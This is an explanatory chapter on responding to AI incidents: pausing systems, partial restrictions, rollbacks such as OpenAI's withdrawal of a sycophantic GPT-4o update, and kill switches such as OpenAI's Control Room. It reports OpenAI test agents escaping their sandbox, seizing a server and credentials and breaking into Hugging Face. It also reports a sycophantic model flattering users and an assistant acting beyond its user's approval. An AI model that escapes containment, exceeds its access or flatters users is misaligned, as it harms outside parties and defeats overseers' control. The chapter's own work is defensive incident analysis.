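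The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, responders had proof that agents had taken control of an internal server, and the tests would put similar agents back in a similar environment. OpenAI had fixed the known weakness without finding out why the agents had exploited it or whether they would look for another. It has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in late August it was still reviewing how its staff had made these decisions.

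### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI reversed the burden of proof for its most serious alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in this system.
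3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The trigger, the time limit and the default are all specified, but three teams make the decision instead of one person. If the research team thinks an alarm is false and the security team disagrees, the default should apply, as long as everyone accepts that such a disagreement means the alarm isn't conclusively false.

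Several other measures in the August technical report were still plans when OpenAI published it.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alert within 30 minutes | A goal |
| Pause unless responders show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | In force for training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools |
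| Authority for paged responders to end an experiment | In force |
| Automatic termination if nobody answers the page | In development |
| A company-wide tool for halting a whole class of evaluations | In development |
| Severity levels that determine when to escalate and what to do | In development |
| A list of the teams that must join each response | Planned |
| Defined rights to pause, isolate, notify outsiders and approve a restart | Planned |

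The pause rule depends on some of the unfinished measures. It applies to violations of a "critical security boundary", so someone has to decide which boundaries are critical. Without agreed severity levels, a responder could treat another network scan as a minor event, and the 30-minute period would never start.

"False positive" needs a definition too. The scan on 27 June happened, so the alarm was literally true and the rule would have required a pause. But a responder who took the term to mean "nothing harmful is going on" might have dismissed the scan as normal behaviour for a hacking test. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by asking whether anyone had authorised the specific action.

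On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 UTC, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But the alert was about unusual use of credentials, and staff linked it to ExploitGym only later. Responders who haven't identified the activity can stop it only by pausing everything that might be responsible, so the tool for halting whole classes of evaluations matters as much as the time limit.

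OpenAI has tested the monitoring part on records of the incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result may overstate how well the system works, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. An earlier alert helps only if it leads to a stop, and the alert on 27 June did not lead to one.

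A later case is better evidence. In September, a configuration error let a model in training reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI then paused the training of its most powerful models until 1 October. OpenAI had not paused training after a similar discovery in June.

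OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Much of that pays for automated layers that filter out false alarms before anyone is paged. OpenAI has not published how many alerts reach its staff or how many of those are false, so outsiders cannot tell whether its teams are likely to suffer from alert fatigue.

Since August, OpenAI has moved some of the decision to stop a system from people to software. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reported in early September that staff still made the decision and that fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems was a goal. A week earlier, CyberScoop had described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own wording was that teams "are expected to pause the activity". At the end of September, OpenAI issued guidelines proposing an alert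 that would page someone and pause the training run at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November a monitor could itself order a stop through a central service called Control Room. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This is a good use of an automatic default because training is supposed to be entirely offline, so there is no innocent reason for a connection and little for a person to weigh up.

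OpenAI also requires an approved safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before a research job can run agents. The researchers who want to run the job therefore have to make the argument when nobody is under pressure to explain an alarm. The quality of these safety cases is uncertain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration.

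### Criticism from Congress

Members of Congress began asking about the response ten days after OpenAI disclosed its role. In a letter of 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the activity in real time. After the August report gave the dates of the earlier alerts, critics turned to the decisions that followed those alerts.

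Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote on 2 September that OpenAI had let its evaluations continue after alerts on 27 June and 5 July. This is slightly unfair about the second alert, since the tests were off for about two days, but they did resume before the break-in. Casar also objected that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that reviewed the agents' behaviour, could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not check what staff saw in May or how staff responded on 19 July.

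Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation a week later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once researchers knew what the agents were doing. He asked OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. According to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, he also requested internal communications and the reasoning behind the leaders' decisions. Those records could show whether anyone with the authority to stop the tests considered doing so in June. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

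Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI had told its board's Safety and Security Committee about the breaches. He also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website, and who suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June and tried to cut off access. If they are right, OpenAI had another early warning, which its chronology leaves out. The researchers are outsiders who relied on the posts, and confirming their suggestion would require OpenAI's internal records.

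### When the people who must stop a system depend on it

The people best placed to stop a system often have the most to lose from doing so. A research team needs its test results, and a product manager's bonus may depend on how many people use the product. When the cause of an alert is unclear, people who want the work to continue will tend to find the innocent explanation more convincing, even if they are acting in good faith.

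OpenAI's pauses show how much can be at stake. The company says its new security requirements have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Blumenthal accuses it of putting performance and profit ahead of public safety, particularly by releasing Astra after disclosing that the model was harder to monitor. California has made a similar allegation in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general claims the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blames a culture that favours growth over safety. These allegations come from the company's opponents, and no court has yet ruled on them.

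OpenAI once withdrew an internal model after it misbehaved, even though staff relied on it. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an OpenAI employee who was encouraged that the company had taken down a "well loved" system even though this slowed its own progress. thezvi credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that the company treated a basic flaw in the model as something better monitoring could manage. A team that depends on a system may be willing to pause it but too quick to accept a fix that lets work resume.

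The simplest remedy is to give the decision to someone whose targets don't depend on the system. The dependent team should still advise, because it usually knows the system best and can recognise false alarms fastest. Pausing by default also helps, because a team that wants to continue then has to produce evidence within the time limit and gains nothing by delaying. Under OpenAI's rule, the research team is among those that judge whether an alarm is false. The rule would be stronger if researchers could supply evidence but not decide whether the alarm is false.

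Staff also need a way to raise a concern outside their own team. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in September OpenAI introduced a process for researchers to report misaligned behaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate. If such a process had existed in May, the team that saw the message board could have used it to report what it saw. That decision still rests with people who work for the company, though.

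Outside assessors have more independence. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work inside the company on questions such as whether its monitors would catch a model working against its developers. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says their access is too narrow. Only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that this kind of work has no established standards and that it expects the access to deepen. Internal messages would be especially useful for studying escalation because they can show whether one team's observation reached another team.

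Assessors who may only evaluate and publish can't stop a system, however good their access. In Washington, Blumenthal's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make independent audits mandatory. The AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in September, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power covers models on the EU market, and the main model in the Hugging Face incident was never on sale.

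A government order is also likely to come late. OpenAI itself did not link its agents to Hugging Face until 20 July, and before then no official could have known which company to call. Outside powers are more useful when a company knows about the harm and refuses to act, or wants to restart too soon. In the first hours of an incident, the decision has to be made by someone on duty who can see the alert and is allowed to stop the system without asking permission.

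## Restricting the system or rolling it back

A responder with permission to act still has to choose what to do. The pharmacy chain can stop its chatbot giving wrong doses without switching it off for the majority of customers, who ask about opening hours and repeat prescriptions. Measures short of a shutdown are usually less disruptive, so the stopping rule justifies them on weaker evidence. But any harm the measure misses will continue, because the system is still running.

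### Deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out a range of such measures for frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. They had catastrophic risks in mind, such as help with designing a pathogen, but most of the list suits ordinary harm as well. It has five groups:

- restrictions on users, such as banning some or admitting only an approved list
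- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering outputs or shortening the text a model can take in
- restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on browsing the web
- shutdown

Developers can combine restrictions with a rollback. In one of the paper's examples, a company learns that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. The company lets safety-critical customers on an approved list keep using the model and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

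The table lists the main partial measures roughly from narrowest to broadest. The times are estimates for a company that built and tested each control before the incident.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Block known inputs | Minutes | A few harmless requests fail |
| Filter outputs | Minutes for an existing filter, days for a new one | Some harmless answers disappear |
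| Limit rates | Minutes | Heavy users wait |
| Restrict users | Minutes for a ban, hours for an approved list | Innocent people lose access |
| Remove tools or permissions | Minutes | The agent can't finish some tasks |
| Require human approval | Hours, because it needs staff | Every approved action takes longer |
| Switch to a simpler fallback | Minutes to hours | Poorer answers or fewer features |
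| Roll back | Hours to a day | Improvements in the new version disappear |

### What each measure stops and how it fails

Operators can block inputs that match known examples, such as a prompt that tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data. This works better against attacks than against errors, because ordinary questions can also produce errors, such as when a parent asks about a child's dose. The block fails when people rephrase the input. Microsoft considers block lists necessary in the first hours but "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because attackers adapt.

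An output filter catches harmful answers however the user phrased the question, and it acts before the user sees them. O'Brien and colleagues want such filters to work automatically where a single output can do the damage, because a person could review the text only after it had gone out. But filters make mistakes. Suppose a service produces 1 million answers a day, of which 2,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter stops 1,800 harmful answers, lets 200 through and blocks almost 10,000 harmless ones.

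Rate limits reduce harm that depends on volume, such as harm from automated abuse or from an agent that repeats a mistake. If a billing agent makes 600 charges an hour and gets one in twenty wrong, a cap of 60 cuts the wrong charges from 30 an hour to three, though the error rate stays the same. For a chatbot that gives wrong doses, a cap prevents harm only by turning customers away, including those who would have received correct answers.

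Restricting users works when a few accounts cause the harm. However, banned users can open new accounts, and a developer may not know who is using an application that another company built on its model. Allowing only approved customers solves part of this, but only if the developer has checked them in advance. Attackers could also break into approved customers' accounts. In an invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping approved customers connected during a wave of attacks but decides against it for this reason.

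Removing tools or permissions is often the most useful way to restrict an agent. The agent that was cancelling customers' contracts could go on drafting reminders without access to the billing system. This measure fails if the agent has another way into the same system, such as a password it has copied, so responders have to revoke the credentials as well as switch off the tool.

With human approval, the agent proposes each action and a person reviews it before carrying it out. This can stop harm that no filter detects, but it needs a lot of people. If the agent proposes 300 actions an hour and a careful reviewer can check 30, full coverage takes ten reviewers. With only two, either a queue builds up or the reviewers start approving actions without reading them. Requiring approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as deletions and payments to new accounts, is usually better.

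A fallback replaces the system with something simpler, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers before an incident, and reserve the right in their contracts to restrict the model. Users of a fallback lose any function that only the full system provides. A fallback also fails if it has the same fault as the full system or can't handle the workload.

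Few companies publish how a reduced service affects their users, but *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) does so for Microsoft's search engine Bing, which reduces its service when overloaded. Every two minutes, a controller chooses among six operating states, from full service to heavily reduced. Engineers tested the reduced states on a small share of users. In the mildest one, a measure of fresh content in the results fell by about 11%, and people on phones reworded their searches 3.5% more often, but they used Bing on as many days as before. Defining the states often took weeks or months, so a team that starts designing its fallback during an incident is unlikely to finish in time. For one service with more than 90,000 small internal processes, the analysis alone took three months.

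### Microsoft's three stages

Microsoft divides these measures into three stages: quick blocks and filters within an hour, broader ones over the next 24 hours, and then a fix at the source, such as an updated classifier or an adjusted model.

Suppose a pharmacist reports that the chatbot recommended the adult dose of a fever medicine for a child. Within the hour, the chain blocks answers about that medicine for children. Over the next day, its staff search the logs for every medicine with a separate dose for children and extend the block to several hundred products. Microsoft considers automation essential at this stage, because people reading one item at a time can't keep up. Finding out why the supplier's update caused the error and fixing it may take weeks.

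The second stage is easy to skip because the first block stops the complaint everyone is talking about. But the same fault keeps affecting medicines nobody has complained about yet. The watch period that Microsoft recommends follows each of the three stages.

All three stages deal with future answers. Parents who were already told a wrong dose need a warning, and the log search in the second stage is a good time to find them.

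### What a rollback requires

A rollback helps only if the harm began with a recent change, and it requires a stored copy of the earlier version. A company that runs its own model can keep the old weights, but one that rents a model depends on its supplier to keep the old version available.

The old model also needs the prompts and tools it worked with. Developers often rewrite a system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede every conversation) to suit a new model, and the old one may respond badly to the new wording. If the update changed a tool's format for dates or amounts, the old model may call the tool incorrectly. Existing conversations will still contain what the faulty model wrote, and any false statements there may mislead the old model. Starting new conversations avoids this, but users lose their context.

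The time the switch takes depends on spare serving capacity. Suppose a service needs 200 servers and has 40 spare, and loading and testing the old model on 40 servers takes 45 minutes. The team loads it on the spare servers, moves a fifth of the traffic to them, and reuses the 40 servers this frees. After five rounds, or three and three-quarter hours, all the traffic is on the old model. If questions about doses make up a tenth of the traffic and cause most of the harm, the team should move them in the first round, which ends most of the harm in 45 minutes.

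Finally, someone has to check that the old version is safe. It may lack a security fix that the new one has, or it may have the same fault, and some systems have never had a safe version. O'Brien and colleagues therefore include withdrawing earlier versions under shutdown, for cases where it is unclear whether going back would help. Running the old version on the requests that produced the harm takes little time and would expose a shared fault. An unchecked rollback can make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

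A rollback changes only the copies a company controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model and remove its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to models that people reach through a developer's own interface, and consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for open models. Rolling back an agent also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file, so responders need a record of those actions to repair what they can.

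### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million.

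The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model for good answers in training. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Before release, the new version generally did well in automatic evaluations. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results and released it.

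Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against release, but that management went ahead because users of that version came back more often. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so its version deserves some weight. On either account, the people who judged the model's manner had doubts, and OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of popularity. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a developer's commentary on OpenAI's review, calls this the biggest mistake.

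The release and withdrawal took six days:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Users complain of excessive praise; OpenAI watches early use and concludes by Sunday that something is wrong |
| Late Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback |
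| Late Tuesday 29 April | All users have the older version |

The prompt change was the quick, partial measure. OpenAI says it was meant to reduce much of the harm, but gives no figure for the reduction. Fortune (2025) reports a hacker's claim that the earlier prompt had told the model to "match the user's vibe", an instruction missing from the later one. Even if the claim is right, the prompt was probably only part of the problem, because new instructions do not undo what a model has learned in training.

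The rollback took around 24 hours, which OpenAI attributes to keeping the service stable and avoiding new faults. Most of the time users were exposed came before the rollback, as more than two days passed between the end of the release and the prompt change, although complaints had begun by the weekend. A slower release would have helped more than a faster rollback, because OpenAI went from a small test to every user in about a day.

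OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that behavioural issues such as deception, unreliability and personality can block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. These rules are sensible ways to prevent a repeat, but they would not make the next rollback faster.

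The rollback made ChatGPT safer by removing what the April update had added, but it left an earlier problem in place. The Decoder reports that OpenAI went back to the March version, which had its own problems with sycophancy. In March, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

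Later attempts to replace GPT-4o showed that withdrawing a model can hurt users who rely on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry. Dupré's *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* quotes OpenAI as explaining that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A company that expects to withdraw a model people rely on should prepare them for the change, or their protests may lead it to restore the model.

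### Containment inside an agent's own loop

People took days to contain the GPT-4o update, and an agent can do a lot of damage in a minute. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, present a system that builds incident response into the cycle in which an agent plans, acts and observes the result. Developers write rules in plain language, each with three parts: the tool that triggers the rule, a description of the incident, and instructions for containing and repairing it. AIR then works in four steps:

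1. After the agent uses a tool, AIR selects the rules for that tool.
2. The agent inspects its surroundings and recent actions and decides whether an incident has occurred.
3. If so, it follows the instructions and abandons its original task. For example, it deletes a sensitive file it has copied into an open folder, then checks that no others remain.
4. It writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

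Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, one that does household tasks in a simulated home, and one that uses a web browser. They gave the agents tasks designed to cause harm, discarded those in which the agent refused or failed, and judged the rest by hand. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired |
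|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 judged repairable |
| Household | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

On average, detection took 7 to 12 seconds and repair took another 11 to 26 seconds. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless household and browser tasks, but with so few tests the true rate could still be around 3%. The checks made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

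The code agent's results also show that some harm can't be repaired. Xiao and colleagues treated the harm as irreversible in 18 of the 25 categories, which account for 445 of the 567 incidents. Some of those labels are debatable, since a programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but the harm was clearly irreversible when the agent posted private files online or deleted them. AIR checks for an incident only after the agent acts, so in these cases it could only try to prevent the next one.

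That prevention seems to work on familiar tasks. Xiao and colleagues ran a sample of 100 code tasks in three rounds, and incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none as the agent added rules. The false-alarm test counted harmless tasks that AIR flagged as incidents, so it doesn't show how often the new rules would block harmless plans.

When the browser agent had to work out its own repair instead of following written instructions, its success rate fell from 98% to 77% and it took about a third longer. Human responders probably also do better with a prepared procedure than with one they invent under pressure.

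AIR's main weakness is that the agent judges its own conduct. That is reasonable for accidents, such as pouring coffee over a television, but it offers little protection against an agent that deliberately works around its limits, like those that broke into Hugging Face. The developers also wrote the rules from descriptions of the same categories of harm that the tests covered. Rules that GPT-5 wrote itself detected 85% to 96% of incidents, but some required impossible actions, such as restoring a deleted file. A company could use AIR for quick repairs, but it should keep a separate monitor, and a way to revoke the agent's access, outside the agent's control.

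### When a restriction hides the fault

A restriction that works well removes the complaints and alerts that would have led someone to fix the cause. This happened at Bing, where one model did not have enough computing capacity and an automatic controller put the service into a reduced state every day, in several data centres, for over two weeks. Result quality and the error rate stayed within their limits, and the service recovered quickly each time, so the shortage looked less serious than it was.

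An earlier failure at Bing had received much more attention. Before the controller existed, a surge in traffic lasting less than ten minutes disrupted one data centre for over four hours. The share of repeated searches that returned the same results fell from about 90% to 63%, and engineers treated it as a severe incident. The controller prevented such disruptions, but this also removed the signal that had prompted people to act.

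Risvik and colleagues responded by measuring how often Bing enters a reduced state, how deep the reduction is and how long it lasts. If a single model causes deeper or longer reductions than usual, engineers now open a severe incident even though the results still look acceptable.

The Bing fault was a shortage of machines, but the same thing can happen when a filter blocks harmful answers. If the pharmacy's filter blocks 50 wrong doses a day, customers stop complaining, and the team may forget that the model is still producing them. Then someone removes the filter as obsolete, or a new wording gets past it. The team should count what the filter blocks each day and keep the incident open while that number stays high. It also helps to give each restriction an owner and a review date, after which someone must justify keeping it or show that the cause is gone.

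## Shutting the system down

Filters, rate limits and rollbacks leave the system running. Responders need a kill switch if these measures don't stop the harm, or if they can't tell which part of the system is causing it. A kill switch is a mechanism, prepared in advance, that halts a system or cuts off its ability to act. An AI agent is hard to halt completely because its parts often run in different places. The model may run in one data centre and the program that carries out its decisions in another, while a bank or an email provider is already acting on the agent's last instructions.

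### What a kill switch has to do

The shutdown switch has to stop every copy of the harmful system while affecting as little else as possible. That requires a current list of what is running, who started it and which model it uses. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were still finding a saved version of the agents' model in use ten days after they began stopping the tests.

The switch also has to work at a layer the system doesn't control. If the stop command is a message asking the agent's program to exit, a program stuck in a loop may never read it, and an agent that can edit the program can delete the code that handles it. Cutting off the program's access to the model or the network from outside avoids both problems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied similar reasoning in interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger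 Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards inside a model or agent framework. It also advised them to run the agent's program, its supporting infrastructure and the model separately where possible, because an agent may find weaknesses in the controls around it.

TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports a speech in which Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued for building kill switches into the hardware itself. He said safety software is built on the assumption that the machines beneath it are secure and that someone can pull the plug. He did not claim that anyone had lost that ability.

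Responders may need a kill switch while other services are failing. On 11 December 2024, a change to the software that collects measurements from OpenAI's machines disrupted all of the company's services for more than four hours (OpenAI, 2024). A kill switch that shares machines, logins or network routes with the services it controls can fail along with them.

Finally, the switch should preserve the evidence. Restarting a machine clears its memory, and rebuilding one can erase its disk, as happened to the message board that OpenAI's agents had been using. It is usually better to cut the machine's network connection, which ends most of the danger, and then copy its memory and disk before changing anything else.

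### Four kinds of stop

When someone reports that an agent has "stopped", they may mean any of four things:

| What responders stop | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | New decisions by the agent | Its program, which can carry out decisions it already has |
| The surrounding program | New steps by that program | Work it has handed to other systems |
| Credentials | New logins and requests | Sessions already open, and requests other systems have accepted |
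| Actions already sent | Anything still waiting | Nothing more, but completed actions stand |

A serious incident may require all four, and different people often control them. The research team may run the program, while the security team manages passwords and an outside company holds the pending actions. A shutdown procedure should therefore list a contact for each.

Credentials are the easiest to overlook, because an agent can collect ones that nobody gave it. The NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity and limited, short-lived credentials, according to SC Media UK. A copy that responders miss remains a way back in until it expires or somebody finds it, so a credential that lasts 15 minutes is safer than one that lasts a year.

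No method of stopping an agent undoes the actions it has completed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, cites a press report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved, and it could not put the customer back. Shutting the assistant down a second later would not have restored the customer's place. Someone at the gym would have had to do that by hand, using a record of the earlier list.

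### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a kill switch for its research machines. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job that uses a model's output, including training, evaluation and data processing, and keeps working when other systems fail. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's program registers with Control Room, names the approved safety case that covers it, and receives a job ID.
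2. Whenever the program wants output from a model, it sends a request with the job ID to an inference engine, which runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if it has permission.
4. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the job ID as stopped.
5. The program can go on sending requests, but the engine refuses them.

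The inference engines check for the stop, so it doesn't depend on the researchers' own code. Raj reports that OpenAI considers that code unsuitable for critical protections because it is decentralised and changes often. The engines have fewer and more uniform code paths, which makes it easier to apply a check to every job. One job ID covers all the models and engines that a job uses, so responders don't have to find each one separately.

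This design has a gap, since a model that runs outside the system never requests permission. According to The Insider, OpenAI constantly checks for such models. Those checks matter as much as the switch, particularly if an agent ever copies a model to another machine.

If Control Room itself goes down, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers, which engineers call failing closed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as saying that this applies whether the cause is a fault or an attacker. An agent that sabotaged Control Room would lose its own access to the model, but a bug in Control Room can also halt all research that depends on it. At launch, failing closed applied only to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

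A laboratory can tolerate a shutdown more easily than an ambulance service can. If a model helps direct ambulances, the service would need a working fallback before it could let the system fail closed.

Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the engines cache permissions from Control Room. They handle too many requests to check each one with Control Room, so an engine that received permission just before the stop can keep producing output until that permission expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in that time, and a job with 1,000 such agents could take 7,000. The delay is tolerable for most kinds of harm, but deletions and payments need a separate check at the moment they happen.

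Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the models that OpenAI's customers use. Raj reports that the company's public services run on more centralised infrastructure, which already has tools for taking a model down. OpenAI's 35-second figure therefore does not show how quickly the company could end harm to the public.

Even in research, the switch ends only the first of the four things in the table, and the job's program can continue with whatever output it already has. OpenAI's other controls should limit the damage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes (restricted environments in which the agents run), further isolation from the underlying computers, and a barrier that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models regularly try to break out. If the barrier holds, a leftover program can still damage other research systems but can't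 reach an outside company.

The 35 seconds is OpenAI's own figure. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has disclosed no independent results under different operating conditions. OpenAI has also not said how often it has used the switch or how many of those stops were false alarms. A useful test would stop real jobs without warning, at busy times and with part of the network down, and count the outputs that appeared after the stop order.

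### How the delay compares with July 2026

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order to stop. In the Hugging Face break-in, almost all of the delay came before any order to stop.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's systems to the alert of 19 July | More than 7 days |
| From that alert to the first stops | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| From the first stops to the discovery of another version in use | About 10 days |
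| Control Room's maximum, from order to stop | 35 seconds |

A faster switch would have done nothing about the first two intervals.

Control Room might have helped more with the third. Its records link each job to an ID, so staff could have searched for jobs that used the same family of models instead of asking teams to report what they had shut down. The version they found on 29 July was only lightly used and there is no sign that it was doing harm, but staff could not have known that before they found it.

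OpenAI's current targets allow 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for responders to show that it is false. The switch then takes 35 seconds, about 1% of the total, so making the decision five minutes faster would save more than eight times as much time as making the switch instant. In the replay of the July activity that Business Today described, the alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in. If responders had met these targets and taken the alert seriously, the agents would have been without a model for at least 29 of those hours.

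### Forty payments already in the queue

Suppose a manufacturer's agent for paying suppliers has started to pay some invoices twice. At 2:00 p.m. an engineer cuts off the model. By then the agent has issued 40 payment instructions of $10,000 each that are still waiting in other systems. Ten of them are duplicates, but nobody knows which.

| Where the instructions are | Number | What responders do |
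|---|---|---|
| The agent's program, which is still running | 6 | Stop the program and save its task list |
| The company's payment queue | 15 | Put the queue on hold |
| The bank, which sends one every four minutes | 19 | Ask the bank to hold those it has not sent |

Calling the bank is most urgent because money that has left is the hardest to recover. If staff call within five minutes, one payment will have gone, compared with seven if they investigate the agent first and call at 2:28. Meanwhile, a colleague should stop the program and hold the queue, or the 21 instructions in it will also go to the bank.

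Revoking the agent's credentials prevents new payment instructions but doesn't cancel the 19 that the bank has already accepted. It can make those payments harder to stop if the bank allows only the account that created a payment to cancel it. The company should therefore have a separate account that can cancel payments but not make them.

Holding the payments is better than cancelling them. Thirty of the 40 are genuine, and those suppliers are waiting for their money. Staff can compare the held instructions with the invoices, release the correct ones and cancel the duplicates. If everything were cancelled, staff would have to re-enter 30 payments by hand, which could introduce new errors.

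Staff need the bank's record of each of the seven payments that have gone, because a missing confirmation does not prove that a payment failed. If two are duplicates, the suppliers can return the $20,000 or deduct it from their next bills. If the agent had been paying a fraudster, the money would probably be lost. The company's accounts may show held invoices as paid, and some suppliers may have received a notice of payment. Someone has to correct those records too. The trace is complete only when staff know the final state of all 40 instructions.

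All this assumes that staff can recognise the agent's payments. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency recommends logging what agents do and making each action traceable to a particular system or user. If the agent had shared a login with the accounts department, the same systems might contain another 300 payments made by people. The company would then have to hold all 340 or check them one at a time while the bank kept sending them.

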